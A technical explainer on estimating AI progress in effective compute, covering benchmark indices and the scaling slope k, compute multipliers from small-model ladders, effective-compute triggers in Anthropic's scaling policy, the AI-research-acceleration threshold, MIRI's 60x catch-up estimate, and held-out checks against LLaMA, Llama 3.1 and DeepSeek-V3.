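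This is feasible for mathematics, where the older models have usable scores on GSM8K. It is much harder for long computer tasks, because if every model in a reference family scores close to zero, we can't measure the effect of additional compute.

### Benchmarks that developers aim for

Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, or publish only favorable results. Ho and colleagues checked for this by dividing benchmarks into two groups. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading AI developers had reported its own model's score on it. The definition is loose because developers can report a score without having trained for the test.

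To make the groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later and kept those with the most results, nine that developers had reported and ten that developers hadn't. They fitted model capabilities separately on each group. Putting the two fits on the same scale required a benchmark in both groups, so they repeated the procedure with each benchmark in turn as the shared one.

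On average, models scored 0.12 raw units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported. Ho and colleagues describe this as about a sixth of a year's progress, which fits the pace after April 2024. At the average pace of 0.55 units a year, it is more than a fifth of a year's progress.

They then checked how often random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps this large. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result is not statistically significant. Random splits produced a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time, so benchmark choice alone can move average scores about as much as the suspected optimisation did.

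At a k of 0.168, a score difference of 0.12 corresponds to a factor of exp(0.12/0.168), or about two, in effective compute. If optimisation had raised the new model's score by 0.12 and left the reference model's score unchanged, the effective-compute equivalent would be about twice as high as it should be. If it had raised both scores by the same amount, the increases would cancel.

We can't tell from this test which of these is closer to the truth, because it averages over models and leaves out the older benchmarks that determine the reference families' scores. We can't run a similar test on the older benchmarks with this data, because developers had reported results on all of those in the paper's list except CommonSenseQA 2.

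### More than one dimension

All these problems would matter less if benchmarks measured one underlying ability with some noise. Burnham used principal component analysis to test how close this is to true. The first component accounts for about half the variation in the scores and gives positive, fairly even weights to all the benchmarks he lists, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. This is good support for a general index.

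The second component gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranking models on it are all Claude models. The five lowest are all from OpenAI. The component is only slightly larger than expected from random data, but it is consistent with the domain indices and with Anthropic's focus on coding.

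The analysis probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled the gaps with averages from the five most similar models, which tends to strengthen patterns already in the data.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. There may be one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may be working separately on many skills because customers want them all. Burnham thinks Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the general score rises partly because developers pay to improve the skills that benchmarks test. Effective compute measured on skills that nobody has paid to improve could then grow more slowly.

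The four-axis version of the ECI gives each model separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question answering, and weights these four skills differently for each benchmark. It also includes human groups as test-takers alongside the models. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional index. Some of the improvement probably comes from including people, who find many puzzles easy that models find hard.

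Fitting the extra axes requires much more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the cells in the table had a score, about six per test-taker. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of axes. The builders had to assume that expert groups are at least as good as less skilled ones on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs gave 18 models different scores on the agentic axis than the other six runs did. All 18 were small or old, like the models used to measure k.

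With four axes, each model would have four compute equivalents, each requiring its own k. We could measure k for question answering from the LLaMA models, but the table has no frontier scores to convert on that axis. We have frontier scores for agentic tasks, but the older model families give almost no information about k there. The single-number ECI avoids this problem by assuming that the benchmarks used to measure k and those used to score frontier models measure the same ability. For frontier models, that assumption may matter as much as the straight-line assumption.

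### How to run the test

A useful test has to vary the benchmarks and recalculate every quantity in the conversion that depends on them. It can proceed as follows:

1. Save a copy of the benchmark results. Choose the new model, the level anchor and the reference families before looking at any answers.
2. Put near-duplicates, such as the two parts of FrontierMath, into groups. Keep or drop each group as a whole.
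3. Drop half of the groups at random and refit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes.
4. Measure k again in each reference family from the new scores. Take S and S₀ from the same fit.
5. Convert, and record both the equivalent and, if a growth rate is wanted, exp(g/k).
6. Repeat about 1,000 times. Report the median and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, along with the share of draws that failed.

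Each least-squares fit takes seconds, so the whole test takes an hour or two. The draws don't need rescaling to the ECI's usual 130 and 150, because the units cancel within a fit.

A draw fails if too few benchmarks remain to place a model in the reference family, or if k is zero or negative. Small, old models have the fewest results, so they will drop out most often. Many failures would mean that k depends on a few benchmarks, and discarding those draws would make the result look more stable than it is.

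Random draws rarely remove a whole subject. If each draw leaves out half of 38 benchmarks, only about one draw in 43 removes every benchmark in a subject that has five. The analyst should also repeat the calculation once without mathematics, once without coding and once without agentic tasks, and publish each result separately. Readers need to know if leaving out coding halves the compute equivalent, which would be hard to see in a range taken from random draws.

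## How AI developers measure effective compute with small-scale experiments

AI companies know how much compute each of their models took, and they can train two small models that differ in a single respect, so they don't have to infer their own efficiency gains from public benchmarks. Comparing the two models gives a compute multiplier, the factor by which that one change to the training recipe cuts the compute needed for the same result. Multiplying together the multipliers for all the changes a company adopts gives an estimate of how much more efficient its whole recipe has become.

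These comparisons usually rely on loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, even for models far too small to do better than guessing on a science test, so the experiments need little compute.

### Training a ladder of models

Details vary between companies, but the basic procedure has five steps:

1. Train a ladder, a series of small models on the current recipe, each with several times the compute of the one before. Settings such as the learning rate need retuning at each size, because one badly tuned model would bend the curve.
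2. Measure every model's loss on the same held-out text and fit a curve of loss against compute.
3. Make one change to the recipe and train a new model, ideally at several of the ladder's sizes.
4. Find the compute at which the old curve reaches the new model's loss, and divide it by the compute the new model used.
5. If the gain is worth having, add the change to the recipe, which then becomes the baseline for the next test.

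The curve usually has the form

loss = E + A × F^(−c)

F is training compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and c are fitted constants.

Suppose the ladder gives loss = 1.70 + 1.00 × (F/10²¹)^(−0.10), where F is training compute in FLOP. The old recipe then reaches a loss of 2.96 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.70 at 10²¹ and 2.49 at 10²². The developer changes the recipe, trains a model with 10²¹ FLOP and measures a loss of 2.66. For the old recipe to reach that loss, (F/10²¹)^(−0.10) must equal 0.96, so F = 0.96^(−10) × 10²¹, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The old recipe would need about 1.5 times as much compute as the new one, so the multiplier is about 1.5.

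This is the same calculation as the index conversion, with loss in place of the capability score. Because the reference recipe differs from the new one by only one change, the answer falls within the range of the ladder and needs no extrapolation. But the result is sensitive to very small differences in loss. If random variation moved the measured loss by up to 0.01 in either direction, the multiplier could be anywhere between 1.36 and 1.67. Repeating the run with different random starting points reduces this error.

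### Three multipliers

Imagine that cleaner data has a multiplier of 1.5, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) 1.3, and a new architecture 1.2. Together they give

1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.34

If the company also triples its physical compute for the next model, effective compute grows by 3 × 2.34, or about sevenfold.

The multiplication is exact if the developer tests each change on top of the ones it has already accepted. Let F₀ be the compute that the original recipe needs for a given loss, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ the compute needed after one, two and three changes. Then

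(F₀/F₁) × (F₁/F₂) × (F₂/F₃) = F₀/F₃

The intermediate recipes cancel unless three teams each test their own change against the original recipe, which is the natural way to work in parallel.

### How well small runs predict large ones

This is useful only if small runs predict large ones. The best-known public demonstration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve of the same form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its forecast, made shortly after the main run began, closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code.

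Meta used a ladder of small training runs, each between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. From the trend fitted to these runs, Meta estimated that a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 4,000 times larger than the largest of them, should use a model with about 402 billion parameters. It trained a model with 405 billion parameters.

These are good results for predicting one recipe at a larger scale. Estimating a multiplier requires more accuracy, because it depends on the gap in loss between two recipes. In the example above, a 1% error in the loss would turn a multiplier of 1.5 into anything from 1.1 to 2.0, so even an accurate loss forecast can leave a change's benefit at full size very uncertain.

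### Where the multiplication fails

Gains from different changes can overlap. For example, a filter that removes bad documents and a new data mix that gives those documents less weight partly fix the same problem. Suppose the second change in the example has a multiplier of 1.3 by itself but only 1.1 after the first. The true total is then 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.98 instead of 2.34. An 18% error is tolerable for three changes, but a company may adopt dozens in a year. If each of 20 multipliers is 5% too high, their product is about 2.7 times the true value.

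Noise also inflates the estimated gain, because a developer who tries 100 changes and keeps those that look best will keep some that were just lucky. Retraining the original and final recipes side by side, with new random starting points, corrects for both problems.

The size of a gain can also depend on scale. The table shows the trend for a change with a multiplier of 1.2 at 10²¹ FLOP, extrapolated to a full-sized run.

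| Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP | At 10²¹ FLOP | Extrapolated to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.2× | 0.87× |
| 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.7× |

A developer who tested only at 10²¹ FLOP would treat these three changes as equally good, although one of them would make the final model worse. In practice, some gains grow with scale and others shrink. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened at larger scales, while the mathematics problems that Meta added to Llama 3's training helped the 8B model but had almost no effect on the 405B model.

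Post-training is the hardest stage to measure this way. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers rather than for predicting text, so it can leave loss unchanged or raise it while the model solves many more problems. DeepSeek-R1 scores 5.6 ECI points more than its base model, DeepSeek-V3. At a k of 4.76 points, that gain is worth about three times the effective compute, and a ladder based on loss would miss it. Developers can build a separate ladder for reinforcement learning that uses the pass rate on a set of problems instead of loss, but the pass rate has a ceiling, and the ladder's multipliers apply only to problems of that kind.

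Even in pre-training, loss can change without any change in the model's capability. A new data mix might lower the loss only because it resembles the held-out text more closely, and splitting text into tokens differently changes the loss per token.

### Effective compute in safety policies

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as approximately "the amount of compute it would have taken to train a model" without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It proposed tracking this with measures such as loss on a test set. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

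The policy also called for a safety buffer. The tests were meant to trigger a warning when a model's effective compute was still about one-sixth of the level of real concern. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, which left a margin of 6/4, or 1.5×.

In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic said that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the buffer, kept the fourfold trigger and extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to put frequent tests ahead of better ones.

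By version 2.2, from May 2025, the definition had become more general. Anthropic described a K-fold increase as a performance improvement on relevant tasks "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". It planned to measure this during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It had no metric for gains after pre-training, so it used six months of calendar time instead.

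Under the same version, if a model needed stronger protection against theft that Anthropic had not yet put in place, the company would pause training any new model that reached that model's effective compute.

The fourfold trigger probably mattered less than it appears to, because the six-month rule would usually have applied first. The policy estimates that physical compute grows 4.2× a year and pre-training efficiency 2.8×, or about 11.8× together, so a fourfold increase takes almost seven months. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework reportedly used a twofold trigger, which would take about three and a half months to reach at that rate, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework reportedly used a sixfold one, which would take about nine months.

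Anthropic's policy no longer has such a trigger. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic mentions the fourfold rule only in the list of past changes. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable", a phrase it does not define numerically.

### Two years of progress in one

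Anthropic has kept using effective compute for longer in another part of the policy, the threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Under version 2.2, a model would cross this threshold if it caused, or was on course to cause, two years of average progress in a single year. Anthropic based the average on the period from early 2018 to early 2024, when it estimated that effective compute grew roughly 35× a year.

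The figure is a product of three estimates:

4.2 (physical compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

At 35× a year, two years of growth would be 35², or about 1,200×, which the policy rounds to 1,000×. The yearly figure is the product of three factors. The factor of 4.2 comes from Epoch AI's data on large training runs. The factor of 2.8 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose regression Whitfill has since criticised. Anthropic calls the factor of 3 an "informal estimate".

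Index scores imply that effective compute grew 26× a year over the whole period that Ho and colleagues studied, but only about 8× a year before April 2024, the part that overlaps most with Anthropic's years. These estimates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's first factor is based on the largest training runs instead of the highest-scoring models, and the index has very little data from before 2023. Without the informal factor for post-training, the policy's figure falls to 11.8×, which is much closer to 8×.

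In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency gains were about 4× a year, up from the 1.7× implied by Hernandez and Brown's 2020 work. He described most individual compute multipliers as small, around 1.2×, with some of 2× and an occasional one of 10×. About eight of the small ones would multiply to 4×. The policy's two efficiency factors multiply to 8.4×, about twice Amodei's guess, even though his guess was for a later period, when he thought progress had sped up. He may have been counting less of post-training, but the gap shows that even insiders' estimates of the total are rough.

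The threshold depends heavily on the baseline. At a k of 4.76 points, growth of 1,000× in one year corresponds to a rise of about 33 ECI points, more than twice the recent trend of 14 points a year. But if the baseline is the index's rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, two years of progress is about 16 points. The frontier has risen by almost that much each year since then, mostly before anyone claimed that AI was doing much of the research.

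Later versions of the policy deal with part of this problem. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the 35× figure in the threshold with a description of a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

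Version 3.4 makes the comparison stricter. According to Anthropic, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and twice the fastest rate it has observed under those conditions over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. AI systems that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

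### From effective compute to an index trend

An index makes it easier to measure whether the pace of progress has doubled. Effective compute grows by a factor of exp(g/k) a year, where g is the yearly gain in the score. If g doubles, the factor becomes exp(2g/k), the square of the old one, so two years' growth happens in one. We can therefore test for a doubling by comparing the score's slopes in two periods. As long as k is the same in both, it cancels, which avoids the largest source of error in the conversion.

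In April 2026, Anthropic introduced such a test in its system card (evaluation report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company adapted Epoch AI's code and combined Epoch AI's public scores with its own results. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of scores, so scores on the Anthropic ECI (AECI) are not comparable with those on the public index.

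To check whether the pace of progress had changed, Anthropic kept only the models that set a new company record, each at its best setting. It fitted two straight lines to their scores over time, one on each side of a break point, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

A ratio of two would mean a doubling, and most of that range is above two. But the measurement is fragile. The later line is fitted to very few models, and Mythos Preview is the last of them in every version of the fit. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to place it precisely, and Anthropic says that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make its strengths look larger or smaller. Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index as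 it would have looked at earlier release dates.

A line through the company's eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above that line, which puts it five months ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, asks whether this jump could be the start of a faster trend. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave little support for this. It was only about 1 point above the old line, within the error bars, although it was not meant to match Mythos Preview.

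Anthropic accepts that its trend bent upwards, but concludes that AI did not double the pace of its research. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews in which the staff responsible for the gains said that AI models had given them no significant help. It can't publish the details because they would reveal the advances. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller than first thought or of a different kind.

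It also argues that the slope is backward-looking. Mythos Preview can't have sped up its own development, and its effect will show only in later models. This is correct, but it means the index can reveal an acceleration only after the company has built and used the system that caused it.

The remaining argument starts from technical staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs compute for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than that. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40×. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a 4× gain speeds up progress by only about 1.3×. The reasoning is sound, but the power depends on Anthropic's own estimate, and the 4× comes from people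 judging their own output.

Little had changed by July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an AECI of 162.1 for that model (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 is the first model in its class to score above the old trend. Anthropic doesn't interpret this as a further acceleration, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. It left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because it doesn't consider the model frontier, even though its score is nominally the highest. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the later slope, since a gain of 0.8 points over Mythos 5 in six weeks is only about 6.5 points a year.

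Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 has not crossed the threshold, based partly on the trend but more on its daily use of the model, in which Opus 5 did not come close to replacing its researchers. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi objects that the tests of autonomy no longer distinguish between models and that the company is "going on vibes". His criticism of the tests is fair. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two of its automated research tasks, and it no longer relies on those tests to rule anything out.

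### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can't see which changes a company accepted, how large their multipliers were, or at what scale the company tested them. They also can't tell whether the company measured overlapping gains together or whether the final model performed as well as the ladder predicted.

The AECI is only a little more open. Outsiders can repeat the method with public scores, but not with the internal benchmarks that make up most of the data. Neither system card gives a value of k for the AECI, and the k from Llama models is for a different index, so outsiders can't convert AECI scores into effective compute. For competitive reasons, Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research.

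Selected reviewers see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For this work, Anthropic shared an internal review and some results from its monitoring for faster research. This is better than no outside check, but Anthropic decided what to share, and readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't inspect.

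The internal method is still far better than converting public scores in most technical respects. The developer knows exactly how much compute it used, including for any teacher model, and can hold the data fixed while changing the algorithm. It sees which changes failed as well as which worked. It can also train more models wherever the curve looks doubtful, whereas the public estimate of k depends on the three or four models per family that Meta released. Public scores are better for assessing finished products, because they reflect post-training and allow comparisons between companies.

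A developer could train models with its complete recipe from a year ago and with its current one, at a stated scale, and report the ratio of compute needed for the same result. This ratio would be useful without revealing trade secrets, and it would count overlapping gains only once. Repeating the comparison at two or three scales would show whether the current recipe's advantage grows with scale.

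## Check the result against known training runs and controlled experiments

An error in the score, the reference line or k produces a compute equivalent that looks as precise as a correct one. Training runs with public compute figures can expose some of these errors. An analyst can hide one model's compute and estimate it from the score, compare models that have the same score or used the same compute, or train old and new designs side by side.

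### Hide a model's compute and predict it

To run a held-out test, we remove one model from the reference family and fit a line through the others. We then use the line to convert the removed model's score into training compute, and compare the result with the compute actually used. LLaMA has four models with published parameter and token counts, so we can run the test four times. We use the scores from the worked fit.

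| Model left out | k from the other three | Predicted FLOP | Actual FLOP | Predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.8 | 3.4 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²² | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-13B | 6.1 | 8.2 × 10²² | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.06 |
| LLaMA-33B | 5.9 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 1.19 |
| LLaMA-65B | 6.6 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 0.78 |

Every prediction is within 25% of the true figure. A line through only the two smallest models puts LLaMA-65B at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 30% too low, even though this means extrapolating to seven times the compute of LLaMA-13B, the larger of the two.

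This result supports a straight line for LLaMA up to 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but a conversion for GPT-5 extends the line to hundreds of times more compute. The test also can't detect an error that raises or lowers all the LLaMA scores equally.

In practice, the conversion often uses a slope k from other model families. A harder test is therefore to start from LLaMA-7B and try to recover LLaMA-65B's compute using only the slopes of the other Llama families in the same table.

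| Source of k | k, ECI points | Predicted FLOP for LLaMA-65B | Predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7.0 | 3.8 × 10²³ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| Average of the two | 5.1 | 8.7 × 10²³ | 1.6 |

The two models are only 15.7 points apart, yet a slope from the wrong family gives a tenfold error. Averaging the two slopes works much better here, partly because one is too high and the other too low.

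The conversion fails the held-out test on Llama 3.1 even with a slope fitted to that family. A line through the 8B and 70B models predicts that the 405B model used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it used 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 3.5 times as much. The estimate is too low because the family's slope drops above 70B, and this test can't show why it drops.

### Compare models with the same score

If an old model and a new one have the same score, S − S₀ is zero and the result doesn't depend on k. The ratio of their training compute is the efficiency gain at that score. This comparison requires equal scores to mean equal capability, but it doesn't require equal intervals on the scale.

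Matching experiments measure how much less compute a new recipe needs to reach a score that an old recipe has already reached. The conversion instead estimates how much compute the old recipe would need to reach a new score, which nobody has tried. The two gains are equal if the recipes' scores follow straight, parallel lines when plotted against log compute. Distillation is an exception because it mainly reduces the compute needed to match an existing score.

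Ho and colleagues used capability bands 0.3 raw units wide to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. In each band, they found the first model with a compute estimate, then looked for later models that used less compute than any before them. If there were at least three such models, they fitted a line to the falling compute. In the ten bands with enough data, the yearly fall ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

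The two highest values, 300× and 400×, come from bands that mostly overlap (1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6), so they are hardly independent. Each band is also 0.3 units wide, which corresponds to a factor of six in effective compute at a k of 0.168. If the first model in a band scores near the top and one trained with less compute scores near the bottom, much of the apparent saving in compute could just reflect the lower score. Ho and colleagues consider the method quite unreliable and use it only as a check on their main estimate.

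The reverse comparison holds training compute roughly fixed, using their narrow compute bands from the earlier check for a changing slope. Across all 19 bands, the best score rose by 0.1 to 1.6 raw units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

Together, the two medians imply a value of k that uses no model family at all. If the score rises by Δb a year at fixed compute, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Solving for k gives

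k = Δb / ln(yearly fall) = 0.4 / ln(10) ≈ 0.17

This estimate of k is almost exactly the family average of 0.168. The agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, because other gains and falls well within the observed ranges would give very different values of k. A gain of 0.3 with a 20-fold fall would imply 0.10, and a gain of 0.5 with a fivefold fall would imply 0.31. The method also uses the same scores and compute estimates as the family-based one, so errors in those could affect both.

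If the compute savings at fixed scores had been much larger than the savings implied by k and the gains at fixed compute, likely causes would have included distillation, a bend in the line, or a k that is too high.

### Short intervals give absurd rates

GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had different training recipes and made different choices about how much compute to use, so the gap doesn't measure a month of progress. Ho and colleagues point out that reading it that way would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹²×, or about 240 million×, a year.

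The yearly rate between two models is

yearly fall = (old compute / new compute)^(1/t)

where t is the gap in years. Any error in the compute ratio is raised to the same power. If one compute estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of 4,096 over one month, 2 over one year and 1.15 over five years.

Ho's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 is more useful than most because the two models came out roughly five years apart. His estimate of 2–5× a year compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over that period, so an error in the compute figures would barely change the yearly rate. The estimate relies on one benchmark, and it could be too high if gpt-oss-20b learned partly from a larger model. Converting the difference in MMLU scores into compute also requires a slope, so the comparison still depends on an assumption like k.

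### The 60× estimate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate of catch-up progress. Its December 2025 analysis, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several score thresholds, it fits a line through the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model.

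The median slope across thresholds is a 16-fold fall in required compute each year, or a halving every 2.9 months. An average of the slopes, weighted by judgment, gives about 60× a year, or a halving every two months. Overall, the author expected 20× for the following year, which is lower than that average, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

The choice of index matters less here than it would for a conversion. Equal differences in an average of percentages can reflect unequal differences in capability, but this method only uses whether each model passed a threshold. The index's mix of tests still affects the result, and it favours recent models because it includes agentic tasks that few developers trained for in 2023.

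The median is a better summary than the average because individual slopes run from 2× to about 30,000× a year, and the largest has a strong effect on the average. That slope comes from the 45-point threshold, where the record begins with Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with much less estimated compute. If we drop that threshold and keep the other weights, the average falls from about 60× to 25×.

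One commenter objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large for removing two models.

In a more serious objection, the commenter argued that the method is unreliable because its slopes vary so much. One threshold gives more than 10¹⁶× a year when less certain compute estimates are included, and the slopes still range from 1.2× to 19,000× a year with only the most certain ones. The author agreed that the exact number deserves little confidence, but argued that most of the slopes were still well above the 3× a year he had previously believed. This reply is fair provided that the method's errors don't all push in the same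 direction, since a noisy method can then provide evidence against a low rate without identifying the right one.

Some of these slopes are probably too steep. Choosing the model with the lowest compute at each threshold favors models whose compute has been underestimated, and the author had to correct several such estimates that were setting the trend. Newer models may also have been optimized more heavily for the benchmarks or seen the questions during training. The author acknowledged both as important limitations. Missing compute estimates for closed models can add to the bias. For example, if OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, including it would make that threshold's slope less steep.

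The author and the commenter agreed less about reasoning models, which need less training compute but use more compute on each question. The author treated the reduction in training compute as real algorithmic progress, while the commenter saw a problem because training compute no longer captures the total compute needed to reach a given result.

Two Alibaba models in the analysis show the trade-off between training compute and inference compute. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About 7.5 months later, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with only 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training, an 11-fold reduction, or 47× a year. But the newer model produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so a large part of the reduction could disappear for a user who cares about total compute.

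DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The author also predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth as much. The sceptical commenter predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a 13-fold reduction, so their forecasts differed much less than their argument suggested. Checking these forecasts requires scores from the 2025 version of the index, because a version with different tests would have a different scale.

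### DeepSeek-V3 from start to finish

DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, has published parameter and token counts. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. We can therefore calculate its pre-training compute and compare that with its equivalent:

1. Calculate the actual compute: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
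2. Look up the score. In Epoch AI's older table, DeepSeek-V3 has an ECI of 132.4.
3. Choose a level anchor. The midpoint of LLaMA's fitted line is at 104.2 points and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.
4. Convert with 5.4 points, the mean k of the three Llama families in that table: exp((132.4 − 104.2)/5.4) ≈ 185, so the equivalent is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
5. Divide by the actual compute: 2.7 × 10²⁵ / 3.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 8.

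DeepSeek-V3's recipe would then be about eight times as efficient as LLaMA's. The models came out 22 months apart, so the gain is about 3.2× a year. The total gain would be 2.5× with the highest single-family slope and 300× with the lowest.

The same line gives suspicious results for other known training runs. Llama 3.1 405B scores about 128 in this table, which converts to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵. If the conversion were right, Meta's 2024 recipe would be only a third as efficient as its 2023 recipe. The discrepancy is nearly the same for GPT-4, which scores about 125. That converts to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵.

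A k of 5.4 is probably too high for this range, either because the slope was wrong from the start or because LLaMA's line flattens at high compute. The other explanation, that Meta's recipe became three times worse, is hard to believe, especially since the 405B score includes post-training and the LLaMA scores don't.

We can work out how much lower k has to be. Suppose Llama 3.1's recipe is exactly as efficient as LLaMA's. The average slope between the LLaMA midpoint and the 405B model is then

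k = (128.1 − 104.2) / ln(3.8 × 10²⁵ / 1.5 × 10²³) ≈ 4.3 points

The 4.3 figure is an upper limit on k as long as Meta's recipe didn't get worse, because any improvement in the recipe would account for part of the rise in score. The same calculation with GPT-4 gives 4.2. GPT-4's compute is much less certain, but the similar result makes it less likely that the low limit comes from one weak Llama model. Both limits are close to the 4.0 points in the 2025 paper and well below the 5.4 from the older table's refits.

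With k set to 4.3, DeepSeek-V3's compute equivalent rises to about 10²⁶ FLOP. This implies that its training recipe is about 30 times as efficient as LLaMA's, a gain of around 6.5× a year. That is close to the central estimate of 6×, though the Llama 3.1 data influence both figures.

A direct comparison of two models also supports a large gain. Llama 3.1 405B used about 12 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored about 4 points lower. If the scores are comparable, DeepSeek's recipe was at least 12 times as efficient at that level, whatever the value of k. Expressing this as a yearly rate would be a mistake, because the models came out only five months apart and a 12-fold gain in five months would be more than 300-fold a year.

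These figures cover only DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, so adding the compute used for post-training and for generating any data from other models would reduce the gain. Leaving these out will matter more for 2026 models with heavy reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would be a useful next test. Its training used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 15% more than DeepSeek-V3, and the same company released it nine months later. If both scores came from the same table, nearly all of the difference between them would reflect changes in the training recipe.

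### Rebuild the gain from experiments

Released models differ in too many ways to show where an efficiency gain came from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used ablations, experiments that change one part of a recipe at a time. The researchers started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual parts with older versions and retuned the learning rate. They compared how much compute each resulting model needed to reach the same loss.

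| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block, which keeps the network's values in a stable range | Normalisation after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

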